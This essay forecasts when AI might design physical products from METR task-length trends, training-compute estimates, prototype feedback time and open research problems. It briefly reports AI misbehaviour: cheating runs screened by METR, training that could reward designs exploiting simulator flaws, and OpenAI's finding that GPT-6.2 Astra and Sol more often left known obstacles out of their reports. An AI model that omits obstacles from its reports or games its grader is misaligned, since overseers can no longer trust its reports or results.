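A forecast needs a rate of progress as well as a starting point. Design benchmarks are too new and change too often to provide that rate, but software has a longer record. METR, a nonprofit, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete and has results for models dating back to 2019. Because task length has no upper limit, unlike a percentage score, a forecaster can extend METR's trend until it reaches a task as long as designing a product.

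### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR first determines how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.

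Each model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success, *p*, on a task of length *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) turns the curve around to give the horizon at any success rate:

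horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, and the result depends heavily on β. METR reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, which is a shallow curve, meaning that the model could do some long tasks but still failed at a fair number of short ones.

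Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### How fast the horizon is growing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added longer tasks, estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Poleg, who tracks METR's results on his website Old/New, reports fitted doubling times of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023, using data through April 2026.

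These estimates differ mainly in which years they include, so a forecaster has to decide whether the recent pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computation. A developer can multiply a small budget many times over in a year, but can't keep doing so once that budget makes up much of its total spending.

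That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR published its newest measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year. The forum post's prediction could still come true in 2027.

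Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or well over a year of progress at recent rates. The interval was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. Human completion times for the long tasks are also uncertain. In January, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In March, it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter. This is a third of a doubling, which matters little for a forecast that spans several doublings.

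Some doublings may also represent more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes (GPT-4) to 40 minutes (o1), which was mostly the easy stretch, but only 14 months to get from 40 minutes to 12 hours. If Fithian is right, progress since 2024 has sped up by even more than the doubling times suggest.

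### A product that takes 1,000 hours

Suppose a product like the grain-store sensor takes 1,000 hours of skilled work, which is about six months for one engineer. The time until a model's horizon reaches that length is

time to milestone = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

In early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A horizon of 1,000 hours is 62.5 times as long as 16 hours, or about six doublings away. At an 80% success rate, the horizon starts at about 3.1 hours and needs 8.3 doublings. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the 80% figure as 4 hours, which would bring the forecast date forward by about six weeks at a four-month doubling time. The last row of the table uses the November figure for Astra and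 counts a working week as 40 hours.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 16 hours at 50% | 6.0 | 17 months | 24 months | 42 months |
| Mythos Preview, 3.1 hours at 80% | 8.3 | 24 months | 33 months | 58 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40 hours at 50% | 4.6 | 14 months | 19 months | 33 months |

The months are counted from each model's release. Astra came out in September 2026, so with a four-month doubling time, the first and last rows both give a date in the first half of 2028. They agree because Astra came out roughly when the trend predicted, but both assume the trend will continue. With METR's newest doubling time of 3.6 months, the Astra row gives about 17 months, or early 2028.

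Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% adds 2.4 doublings, or nine to ten months at the middle rate. Even an 80% success rate would be poor for a buyer of finished designs.

### From software to products

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work on other domains, METR found similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference in horizon equals 3.3 doublings. If the horizon for product design is a tenth of the one for software, the forecast date is 13 months later with a four-month doubling time, or 23 months later with a seven-month doubling time. If it is a hundredth, these delays double.

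Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, which would make it harder to allow for than a fixed gap like this one. Using data from inside the companies, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend with a general index of AI capability are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. A factor of 33 is only five doublings, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly between June and October than such estimates predict.

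Part of the gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that specialists might be up to ten times faster, which still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. The growth comparison covers only a few months at one company, and Naam adjusted the level himself to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The comparison gives reason to doubt a steady four-month doubling on practical work, but it has too little data to establish a different rate. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI itself reports fairly quick gains on longer tasks, with agents completing nearly half of those it estimates at two to four hours.

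METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks penalize a mistake. Designing the grain-store sensor would differ in all these respects. The designer has to deal with the farmer and the manufacturer, stay under a cost limit, and avoid ordering a €15,000 mould for a case that doesn't close. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. Similarly, the files for OpenAI's voice-controlled device were complete, but a factory could not build from them without revisions.

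Physical tests add waiting time that a horizon doesn't include. If each prototype takes three weeks, three rounds take nine weeks, however quickly the system designs. Slow tests probably also make the work harder for AI. A software agent can run its program hundreds of times and learn from each error, but the milestone rules allow a designer only three prototypes. A hardware task that takes a person 40 hours is therefore likely to be harder for a current agent than a 40-hour software task.

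### When a project is many tasks

METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A design project falls somewhere between many short tasks and one long task, because different people can work on the case, the circuit board and the firmware, but each part limits the design choices for the others.

Splitting up the project doesn't help much by itself. The two Mythos Preview figures give a β of about 0.845. On that curve, a model needs a 50% horizon of about 13,500 hours to complete a 1,000-hour project 90% of the time. If the project is split into ten 100-hour pieces, the model has to get each piece right about 99% of the time for the same 90% success rate, which takes a 50% horizon of about 22,000 hours.

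Smaller pieces help because a person or a program can test each one before the next begins. With a perfect test, a model with a 50% horizon of 100 hours could try each piece up to seven times. If its attempts were independent, it would finish all ten pieces 92% of the time. Astra is between one and two doublings away from 100 hours, and more than eight away from 13,500 hours. At four months per doubling, the difference between reaching the two horizons is more than two years, which is longer than the gap between the earliest and latest dates in Astra's row of the table.

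However, repeated attempts at a task are not fully independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed on every attempt at another third. If each of a project's ten pieces had a one-in-three chance of being one the model could never complete, it would finish all ten less than 2% of the time. Good tests bring the date forward only if the model can use a failed test to find a different approach, which is easier with a circuit simulator than with a single broken prototype.

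### How much weight the trend can bear

The best reason to trust the trend is that it has lasted since 2019, through several changes in how companies build and train models. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a fixed date. The trends at 50% and 80% success are also very similar, so the growth doesn't depend on choosing one of those thresholds. People close to the data have tended to underestimate progress. A researcher who now works at METR made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and wrote a month later in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that those for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

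Some critics think METR's figures are too low. People also fail more often on longer tasks, and *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* accounts for this by comparing how quickly success falls off for models and for people. By Claude Opus 4.5, the two slopes were about the same. The horizon then depends on where two nearly parallel curves cross, so a tiny change in either produces an absurd number, in this case about 840,000 years. That is a good reason not to use such figures in a forecast, but the underlying point is fair, because a 50% success rate looks less weak on tasks that many skilled people also fail.

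Critics on the other side object to what the chart leaves out. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a 50% success rate a low bar, notes that METR has no data at 95% or 99%, and adds that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. METR agrees that it cannot accurately measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks. Witkin argues that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. Witkin's objection matters less for forecasting, because if every time were double the true value, the forecast date would move by one doubling time and the growth rate would not change.

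A more serious problem is how far the trend has to be extrapolated. A 1,000-hour task is 25 times as long as the latest measurement. To check whether the trend holds that far, timing three people on each of 30 such tasks would cost $13.5 million at $150 an hour, a rate METR has used for skilled work. Each person would need about six months per task. Models could well become able to complete tasks this long before anyone has a good way to test whether they can.

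METR has also tried measuring by cost instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made more than 20 times faster. For each model, METR estimated the budget above which a skilled person would be better value. These budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the two best models sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. Every change was scored automatically, so conditions were close to ideal for AI. The task was still hard because people had already found the easier improvements, as they have for most products on the market. The Decoder notes that newer models could produce different results.

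The trend is probably the best available guide to what AI will do in software over the next two or three doublings. It is a much weaker guide over eight or ten, because a small error in the doubling time accumulates. Ten doublings take three years if each takes 3.6 months, and almost six years if each takes seven months.

### What horizons imply for each milestone

Milestone A, a single documented success with a known kind of product, doesn't need a 1,000-hour horizon. If Astra's curve has the same shape as Mythos Preview's, a 40-hour horizon means about a 6% chance of completing a 1,000-hour software task. A developer who tried 36 such tasks would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. This estimate extends the curve far beyond the measured tasks, and products are probably harder than software. Still, it supports the earlier conclusion that the date of milestone A depends mostly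 on when somebody runs the test.

Horizons are most useful for milestone B, which combines long tasks with high reliability. To have a good chance of solving 96 of 100 problems, a system needs a true success rate of about 97.5%. If each problem is an undivided 1,000-hour task, that rate requires a 50% horizon of about 76,000 hours, 10.9 doublings from Astra's level. Reaching it would take 39 months at the newest doubling time, or 76 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, which gives a range from about the end of 2029 to the start of 2033.

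Those dates depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Many products in the milestone's class are simpler than the one assumed here, and if the typical product takes 200 hours, 2.3 fewer doublings are needed. If horizons in product design are a tenth of those in software, 3.3 more are needed. Reliable tests between stages could bring the date forward by years, while a growing gap between benchmarks and real work would push it back. The calculation still shows why milestone B could come years after AI reaches a 1,000-hour horizon at 50% success, which on the faster trends happens between late 2027 and mid-2028.

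Milestone C also requires the designs to be new, and time horizons are a poor guide to whether AI can produce new designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task is close to designing a product, but choosing a promising new idea also takes judgement. The same models do far better on work that a program can check.

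Invention also has no natural length in working hours. METR calculates a task's length from the times of people who succeed, and a problem that nobody has solved has no successful times to average. Even for solved problems, a successful inventor's hours don't include the time spent by everyone who tried and gave up. Two of the main contributors to the volunteers' training project told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. A forecaster could estimate how long it takes to turn a good idea for a grain-store sensor into a finished product, but would have no comparable figure for coming up with the idea.

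## Estimating how long training would take

Time horizons can help forecast when AI will have a capability, but they don't show how long it would take to train a model that has it. Training time depends on how long the chips take to do the arithmetic (computing time) and how long the tests take to score the model's attempts (feedback time). Getting test results could take years if a model learns from prototypes, but a model learning from text needs no separate tests because the text already contains the correct next word.

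### Computing time

The estimate is a single division:

computing time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful speed per chip)

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per training token for each parameter in use.

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is a useful example because the numbers needed to estimate its training compute are public. According to Microsoft AI (2026), the model has a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them at a time. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, reports that pre-training covered 30 trillion tokens on 8,192 Nvidia B200 chips. The training compute was therefore about 6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

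A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the run had achieved 40% of that, a common planning assumption, it would have taken ten days. By Lockwood's figures, the chips computed for 459 hours, or 19 days, so their useful speed was about a fifth of the rated speed. He infers another 51 hours went on hardware faults, restarts, saving copies of the model and similar delays, which brings the total to 21 days.

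A second run shows how accurate such estimates are. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 13 billion parameters at a time and trained on 17 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the useful speed of Microsoft's chips, 2,048 chips would finish in 16 days. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* gives a budget of just over 30 days on 2,048 B300s, a newer chip. The estimate is about half the budgeted time, an error that is large for an engineer planning a run but hardly matters in a forecast measured in years.

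Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 80 times as much as Microsoft's. It puts the cost at $490 million, which implies about 240 million chip-hours on Nvidia's older H100s. That would take 100 days on 100,000 chips or 50 days on 200,000. Within limits, a developer with enough money can choose how long a run takes by changing the number of chips.

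### Why training runs don't last for years

A developer who can't afford more chips could simply let the run continue for longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why this stops paying off. Suppose two developers want the best possible model by the same date. One starts now, and the other waits for better chips and better training methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of *L* years that ends on that date achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

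L × e^(−gL)

The first factor grows as the run gets longer, and the second shrinks because a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. Their product is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*.

Epoch AI has updated the inputs. It estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that chips do 1.35 times as much per dollar. The rate *g* is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. With these values, the formula gives the following results:

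| Length of run | Useful training, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 1 year | 94% |
| 2 years | 46% |
| 4 years | 6% |

A developer therefore loses little by training for a year but a great deal by training for four. The exact limit depends on what else changes while the developer waits. Using growth rates from 2022, Sevilla and colleagues calculated a limit of 1.2 years, or 6.5 months if budgets also keep growing. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer spends the growing budget on new chips during the run, which raises the limit to 10.2 months. Developers who rent chips have a reason to train for less time, because they can wait and then rent more chips.

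Actual runs have been shorter. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, and large runs such as the one for Llama 3 have often taken up to 90. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. At that pace, training time would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. The Microsoft and Arcee runs lasted three or four weeks, but they trained mid-sized models. The companies with the largest models publish little about how long they train them.

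The formula may also describe developers' decisions poorly. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the theory against actual runs. A reply published with it defends the theory but concedes that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still predicts that a limit of about a year will hold while chips and algorithms keep improving this fast.

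Larger data centres also shorten training runs of a given size. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Jaeho Lee (2025) calculated that by December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could have done 23 runs the size of GPT-4's a month. At that rate, a run that once took three months would take little more than a day.

If a model that designs products needs more compute, that should delay the start of its training run more than it lengthens the run. If it needed 100 times the compute of Grok 4, developers would wait for more computing power rather than train it for 30 years. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would reach the necessary scale about three years after Grok 4 and then train for some months.

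### Feedback time

More chips don't make glue dry faster. When a model learns from tests of its own designs, the time the tests take is

feedback time = (episodes ÷ parallel tests) × time per episode

An episode, as before, is one attempt that ends in a score. The result depends mostly on whether the tests are simulations or physical prototypes:

| Episodes | Parallel tests | Time per episode | Feedback time |
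|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulations | 10,000 machines | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 100,000 prototypes | 100 rigs | 2 weeks | 38 years |
| 1,000 prototypes | 100 rigs | 2 weeks | 140 days |

Two weeks per prototype is optimistic, since the prototypes of OpenAI's voice-controlled device took up to a month. At four weeks per episode, the estimate in the last row becomes 280 days.

A developer would therefore use simulation for nearly everything. With 99,000 simulations and 1,000 prototypes, the simulations take less than ten hours and the prototypes take 140 days, so 1% of the episodes take up almost all of the time. The prototypes also account for much of the cost. At the €20,000 per design assumed earlier, 1,000 prototypes cost €20 million, while 100,000 would cost €2 billion.

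Buying more rigs shortens training only up to a point. With 1,000 rigs, the developer could test all 1,000 prototypes at once and finish in two weeks, but the model would have to choose every design before seeing any results. With 100 rigs, the model gets ten rounds of results and can change its approach after each one. If learning the job takes 50 rounds of two weeks each, training will take almost two years, however many rigs the developer owns.

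With so few real tests, it makes sense to use them where the simulator is least reliable. For the grain-store sensor, the developer might build prototypes mainly to learn how radio waves travel through damp grain and whether dust blocks the vent, then correct the simulator and run another 10,000 simulations. Each real test then scores the prototype and also makes the simulated scores of thousands of later designs more accurate.

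### Biological anchors and the length of a task

An influential forecast from 2020 implied that long tasks would also need far more computing. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate the compute needed to train an AI system that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. She based her estimates on biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain. Her main formula multiplies three terms:

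training compute = operations per second × seconds per learning signal × number of learning signals

The middle term, which she called the effective horizon length, is how long the model must act before it receives feedback on its performance. It differs from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete. The number of learning signals scales with the number of parameters raised to the power of 0.8.

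Her example was a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ operations per second, and one hour of play per learning signal. Her formula gives 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 signals, or about 65 billion. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds and 10¹¹ operations per second gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. If each signal came from a 1,000-hour design project, training the same small model would take a thousand times as much compute, or about 40 times as much as training Grok 4.

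For a model on the scale of the human brain, the median estimates were far higher: 10³¹ FLOP if signals arrive about every half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ if they arrive about every nine hours, and 10³⁸ if they arrive about once a year. A 1,000-hour project falls between the last two intervals. Cotra thought long intervals might be necessary because the system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, an ability that evolution selected for over generations lasting months or years.

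Cotra was very unsure of this term and listed several ways to reduce it. People can reward a promising step long before the project ends. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or apply a strategy learned on small problems to larger ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about 2 minutes but beat people in games of about 20 minutes, because its excellent fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra also noted that a model doesn't have to run while it waits for a result. If it designs a sensor in ten hours and the prototype then sits in grain for two weeks, the wait delays feedback but adds almost nothing to the ten hours of computing.

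The average length of a signal also depends on the mix of short and long signals. In one of her calculations, some share of the training uses one-second signals, the same share of the remainder uses signals ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average signal is 15 minutes long if that share is 80% and 4.4 years long if it is 20%. The difference comes almost entirely from how many of the very long signals the model needs, which nobody knew in 2020.

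### What later practice suggests

Her overall forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late, but the assumption about task length was not the main reason. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to faster progress in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Together with growth in computing, this made the effective compute for training grow by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

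Faster growth also makes the dispute about task length less important. The shortest and longest signals in Cotra's main estimates give totals that differ by a factor of ten million. With growth of 3.6 times a year, developers would need 12.6 years to make up that difference. Growth of 10.7 times a year would cut this to 6.8 years, still a large gap for a forecast of product design.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that METR's results rule out the version with the shortest signals, because AI can already do tasks much longer than a few seconds and still falls short of human-level intelligence. This seems to confuse the length of the training signal with the length of the tasks a trained model can do. Language models learn mostly one token at a time, and the best can now finish tasks that take a person about a week. If anything, this suggests that training on short signals can teach models to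 do longer tasks than Cotra feared, though developers have also added reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

Cotra herself later took short signals more seriously. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she wrote that the first transformative systems might not need to learn new skills efficiently, because automating AI research would be enough to speed up everything else. She thought programming suited short signals partly because most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code. By contrast, much of the thinking and experimenting behind a biology result never appears in the paper. Physical products are more like biology, since a finished drawing rarely records why the designer rejected the alternatives.

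In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra adds that few projects are one long task. A software project that takes many person-months may really be a collection of tasks lasting a few weeks each, and agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep such a project moving. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. The developer of a physical product also has to find out whether the pieces fit together, and can learn some of this only from a complete prototype.

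There is little direct evidence on the assumption. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* discusses reinforcement-learning experiments in which the compute needed followed a power law in model size, as Cotra had assumed, but with a multiplier that varied a lot between environments. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use task length to predict training compute in practice, because the length is hard to measure and developers can do most of the training on short tasks. So if a design project takes six months, it is better to estimate how many results the model needs that only a long project can supply than to multiply the training estimate by six months.

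### Ways around slow feedback

Developers can shorten feedback by replacing a slow test with a learned surrogate, a neural network that predicts the test's result from earlier examples. Suppose a detailed simulation takes one machine a day and the developer has 1,000 machines. Scoring 100,000 designs would take 100 days. If 5,000 simulations are enough to train a surrogate, running them takes five days, and the surrogate can then score the remaining designs in minutes. The Princeton group's method for radio chips works this way, though engineers still have to check the designs it finds.

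A surrogate can also stand in for human raters. Cotra describes training a small model on a limited number of human ratings to predict what people would approve of, then using its predictions to train a much larger model. This works only if the raters can recognise a good design, but the experts who judged patent-based product ideas could not agree on which were technically sound.

Records of past designs also save time, because the tests have already been run. If a manufacturer has reports on 10,000 prototypes that took two weeks each to test, a developer with 100 test rigs would need almost four years to reproduce them. The records also stay useful when a better model comes along, unlike a half-finished training run. Patents are a poor substitute because they mostly leave out failures. Even good records cover only the designs that people chose to build, so they miss some of the mistakes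 a model would make. They may also help less with unfamiliar kinds of product, as happened with the small model trained on BenchCAD's parts.

Transfer from a general model reduces the number of training episodes needed. A model that already knows what a capacitor does and how to write CAD code can use its prototypes to learn about manufacturing. The 2026 evidence is strongest for transfer, since general-purpose models led BenchCAD 2.0 and one designed OpenAI's voice device. It is unclear how much those models had been trained on engineering tasks, so the results don't show how many physical tests transfer can avoid.

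Automated laboratories shorten each episode and make it cheaper to run more tests in parallel. Suppose that making and testing a prototype takes only three of the fourteen days, and the rest go on shipping, queues and waiting for a technician. A laboratory that eliminated those other eleven days could do 1,000 tests on 100 rigs in 30 days instead of 140. Automation is easiest when every test has the same form, as in much of chemistry, where a robot can fill hundreds of identical wells. A laboratory for household products would have to switch between tasks, such as moulding a case one day and winding a spring the next. Automation also wouldn't shorten processes that are slow in themselves, such as the ageing of a seal. Engineers can age a seal faster by heating it, but they then have to assume that weeks at a high temperature affect it in the same way as years at a lower one.

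### The gap between simulation and reality

All of these methods except the automated laboratory train the model partly on predictions, so the developer needs to know how often the predictions are wrong. Suppose 20% of a model's designs would work, and the simulator passes 95% of those but also 10% of the designs that would fail. Out of 1,000 designs, it passes 190 good ones and 80 bad ones, so only about 70% of the designs that pass will work. Further training can lower that share, because it rewards the model for any design that passes, including those that exploit a flaw in the simulator.

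The gap depends heavily on the kind of product. It was small for NASA's evolved antenna but is probably larger for robots, where a wrong assumption about friction can let a bad design pass simulation. The cases from 2026, such as the printed device that retrieved a cup and OpenAI's voice device, each involve only one or a few products, too few to estimate a failure rate. A developer could estimate one by building 100 designs that had passed simulation. If 70 worked, the true success rate would probably be within about 9 percentage points of 70%.

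Milestone B allows three prototypes per problem, which could make up for much of the gap. If each has a 70% chance of working and the failures are independent, at least one works 97% of the time, close to what a system needs for a good chance of passing. But if the simulator models grain as air, the second and third sensors will fail for the same reason as the first. The system has to work out from a failed prototype where the simulator is wrong, and it can only practise that on real failures or on simulators made deliberately inaccurate.

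If 1,000 to 3,000 real tests are enough, 100 rigs could run them in 5 to 14 months, and much of the computing can happen at the same time. Training would then take roughly a year once the developer had a working method, which may take years of research to find. If the model needs 100,000 real tests, even 1,000 rigs would take almost four years, and the tests would cost about €2 billion. A developer could narrow this range by training copies of one model on 100, 300 and 1,000 physical tests and comparing how often their designs work for kinds of product not included in their training. If the success rate is still rising steeply at 1,000 tests, the longer estimates become more plausible.

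## Estimating the research still needed

A year-long training run can begin only when the developer knows what to train the model on and how to score its designs. Nobody can calculate how long that research will take, but a forecaster can estimate it by listing the abilities that current systems lack and judging whether each needs more scale, more data or a new method. More scale, meaning bigger models and more training of the present kind, mostly takes money, so developers can plan it. More data takes longer if companies or laboratories have to collect it. A new method might take a month or twenty years to find. The forecaster then compares the total with earlier projects and adjusts it for the help that researchers get from AI.

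### What milestones B and C still need

Misplacing parts in an assembly is the most common failure on BenchCAD 2.0, and fixing it probably requires only more scale. A program can score placement exactly, so a developer can generate millions of practice assemblies. OpenAI's reported jump from 0.594 to 0.875 suggests that this kind of training already works. Progress was just as quick on CORE-Bench, another test with known answers, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

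To handle tolerances, AI needs data more than scale, because the calculation is easy. In the earlier example, five stacked parts may each be up to 0.1 millimetres too thick, and the clearance is 0.3 millimetres. If their thicknesses vary independently along a bell curve, and 0.1 millimetres is three standard deviations, the stack has a standard deviation of √5 × 0.1/3, or 0.075 millimetres. Only about one case in 30,000 will then fail to close. But if all five parts come from a machine that makes everything 0.08 millimetres too thick, every stack is 0.4 millimetres too tall and no case closes. Only measurements from the factory would reveal this, and factories rarely publish them.

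Design for manufacture also looks like a data problem. If nobody edited the files for OpenAI's voice device, then Astra used the manufacturer's comments to fix the shapes that the factory could not make. That would mean it could use the knowledge when given it, but had previously either lacked it or failed to apply it. Manufacturers have sent customers a huge number of such comments, but a developer would have to persuade many firms to share them.

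There is less evidence that scale improves a model's judgement of what people would find useful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is extremely poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one critic's summary of early reactions. If he is right, a model could calculate the grain-store sensor's battery life correctly and still put the device's only button where a farmer in gloves can't press it. Records of which products people kept using, and why, might help, but few exist. Milestone B limits the problem because the customer describes the need and answers questions. Under milestone C, the system also has no existing product from which to learn what customers will accept.

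AI systems may also need a new method for knowing when a design is wrong. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors rejected both results. The agents' own automated reviews had already found many of the faults the authors raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. They dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. Still, a system that has only three prototypes would need to change course when it finds a fault.

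More training could make this worse if it rewards designs for looking right to a grader. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

The years in this table are rough judgements. They assume that the research continues at its present size and gets no help from AI.

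| Missing ability | Likelier remedy | Years of research |
|---|---|---|
| Placing parts in assemblies | More scale | 1 |
| Tolerances | More data, from factories | 2–4 |
| Design for manufacture | More data, from manufacturers' comments | 3–5 |
| Judging usefulness | New method, or new records of products in use | 3–10 |
| Knowing when a design is wrong | New method | 3–10 |

Different teams can work on all five abilities at once, so the total research time depends on the slowest one. If each ability independently has an 80% chance of being good enough by the end of 2030, the chance that all five will be is only 33%, because the chances multiply, as they do for the stages of a design. The chance would be closer to 80% if one general advance fixed all five together.

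### AlphaFold and self-driving cars

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example of how fast research can go when the test and the data already exist. Biologists began depositing measured structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, in 1971, and it held about 170,000 by 2020. Since 1994, a contest called CASP had asked research groups every two years to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best median score stayed at about 40 out of 100 or lower from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind started work in 2016, scored about 59 in 2018, redesigned its system and scored 87 in 2020. The resulting paper has 34 authors. Training the model took about eleven days, after four years of research and almost fifty years of data collection by biologists.

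Self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations long before they became dependable. In 1995, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a 2,850-mile trip across the United States while researchers worked the pedals. Google began its own project in 2009. That project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, 25 years after the minivan's trip, and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Waymo raised about $11 billion between 2020 and 2024 alone. The last 2% took so long because there are a great many kinds of unusual situations on the road, each of them rare.

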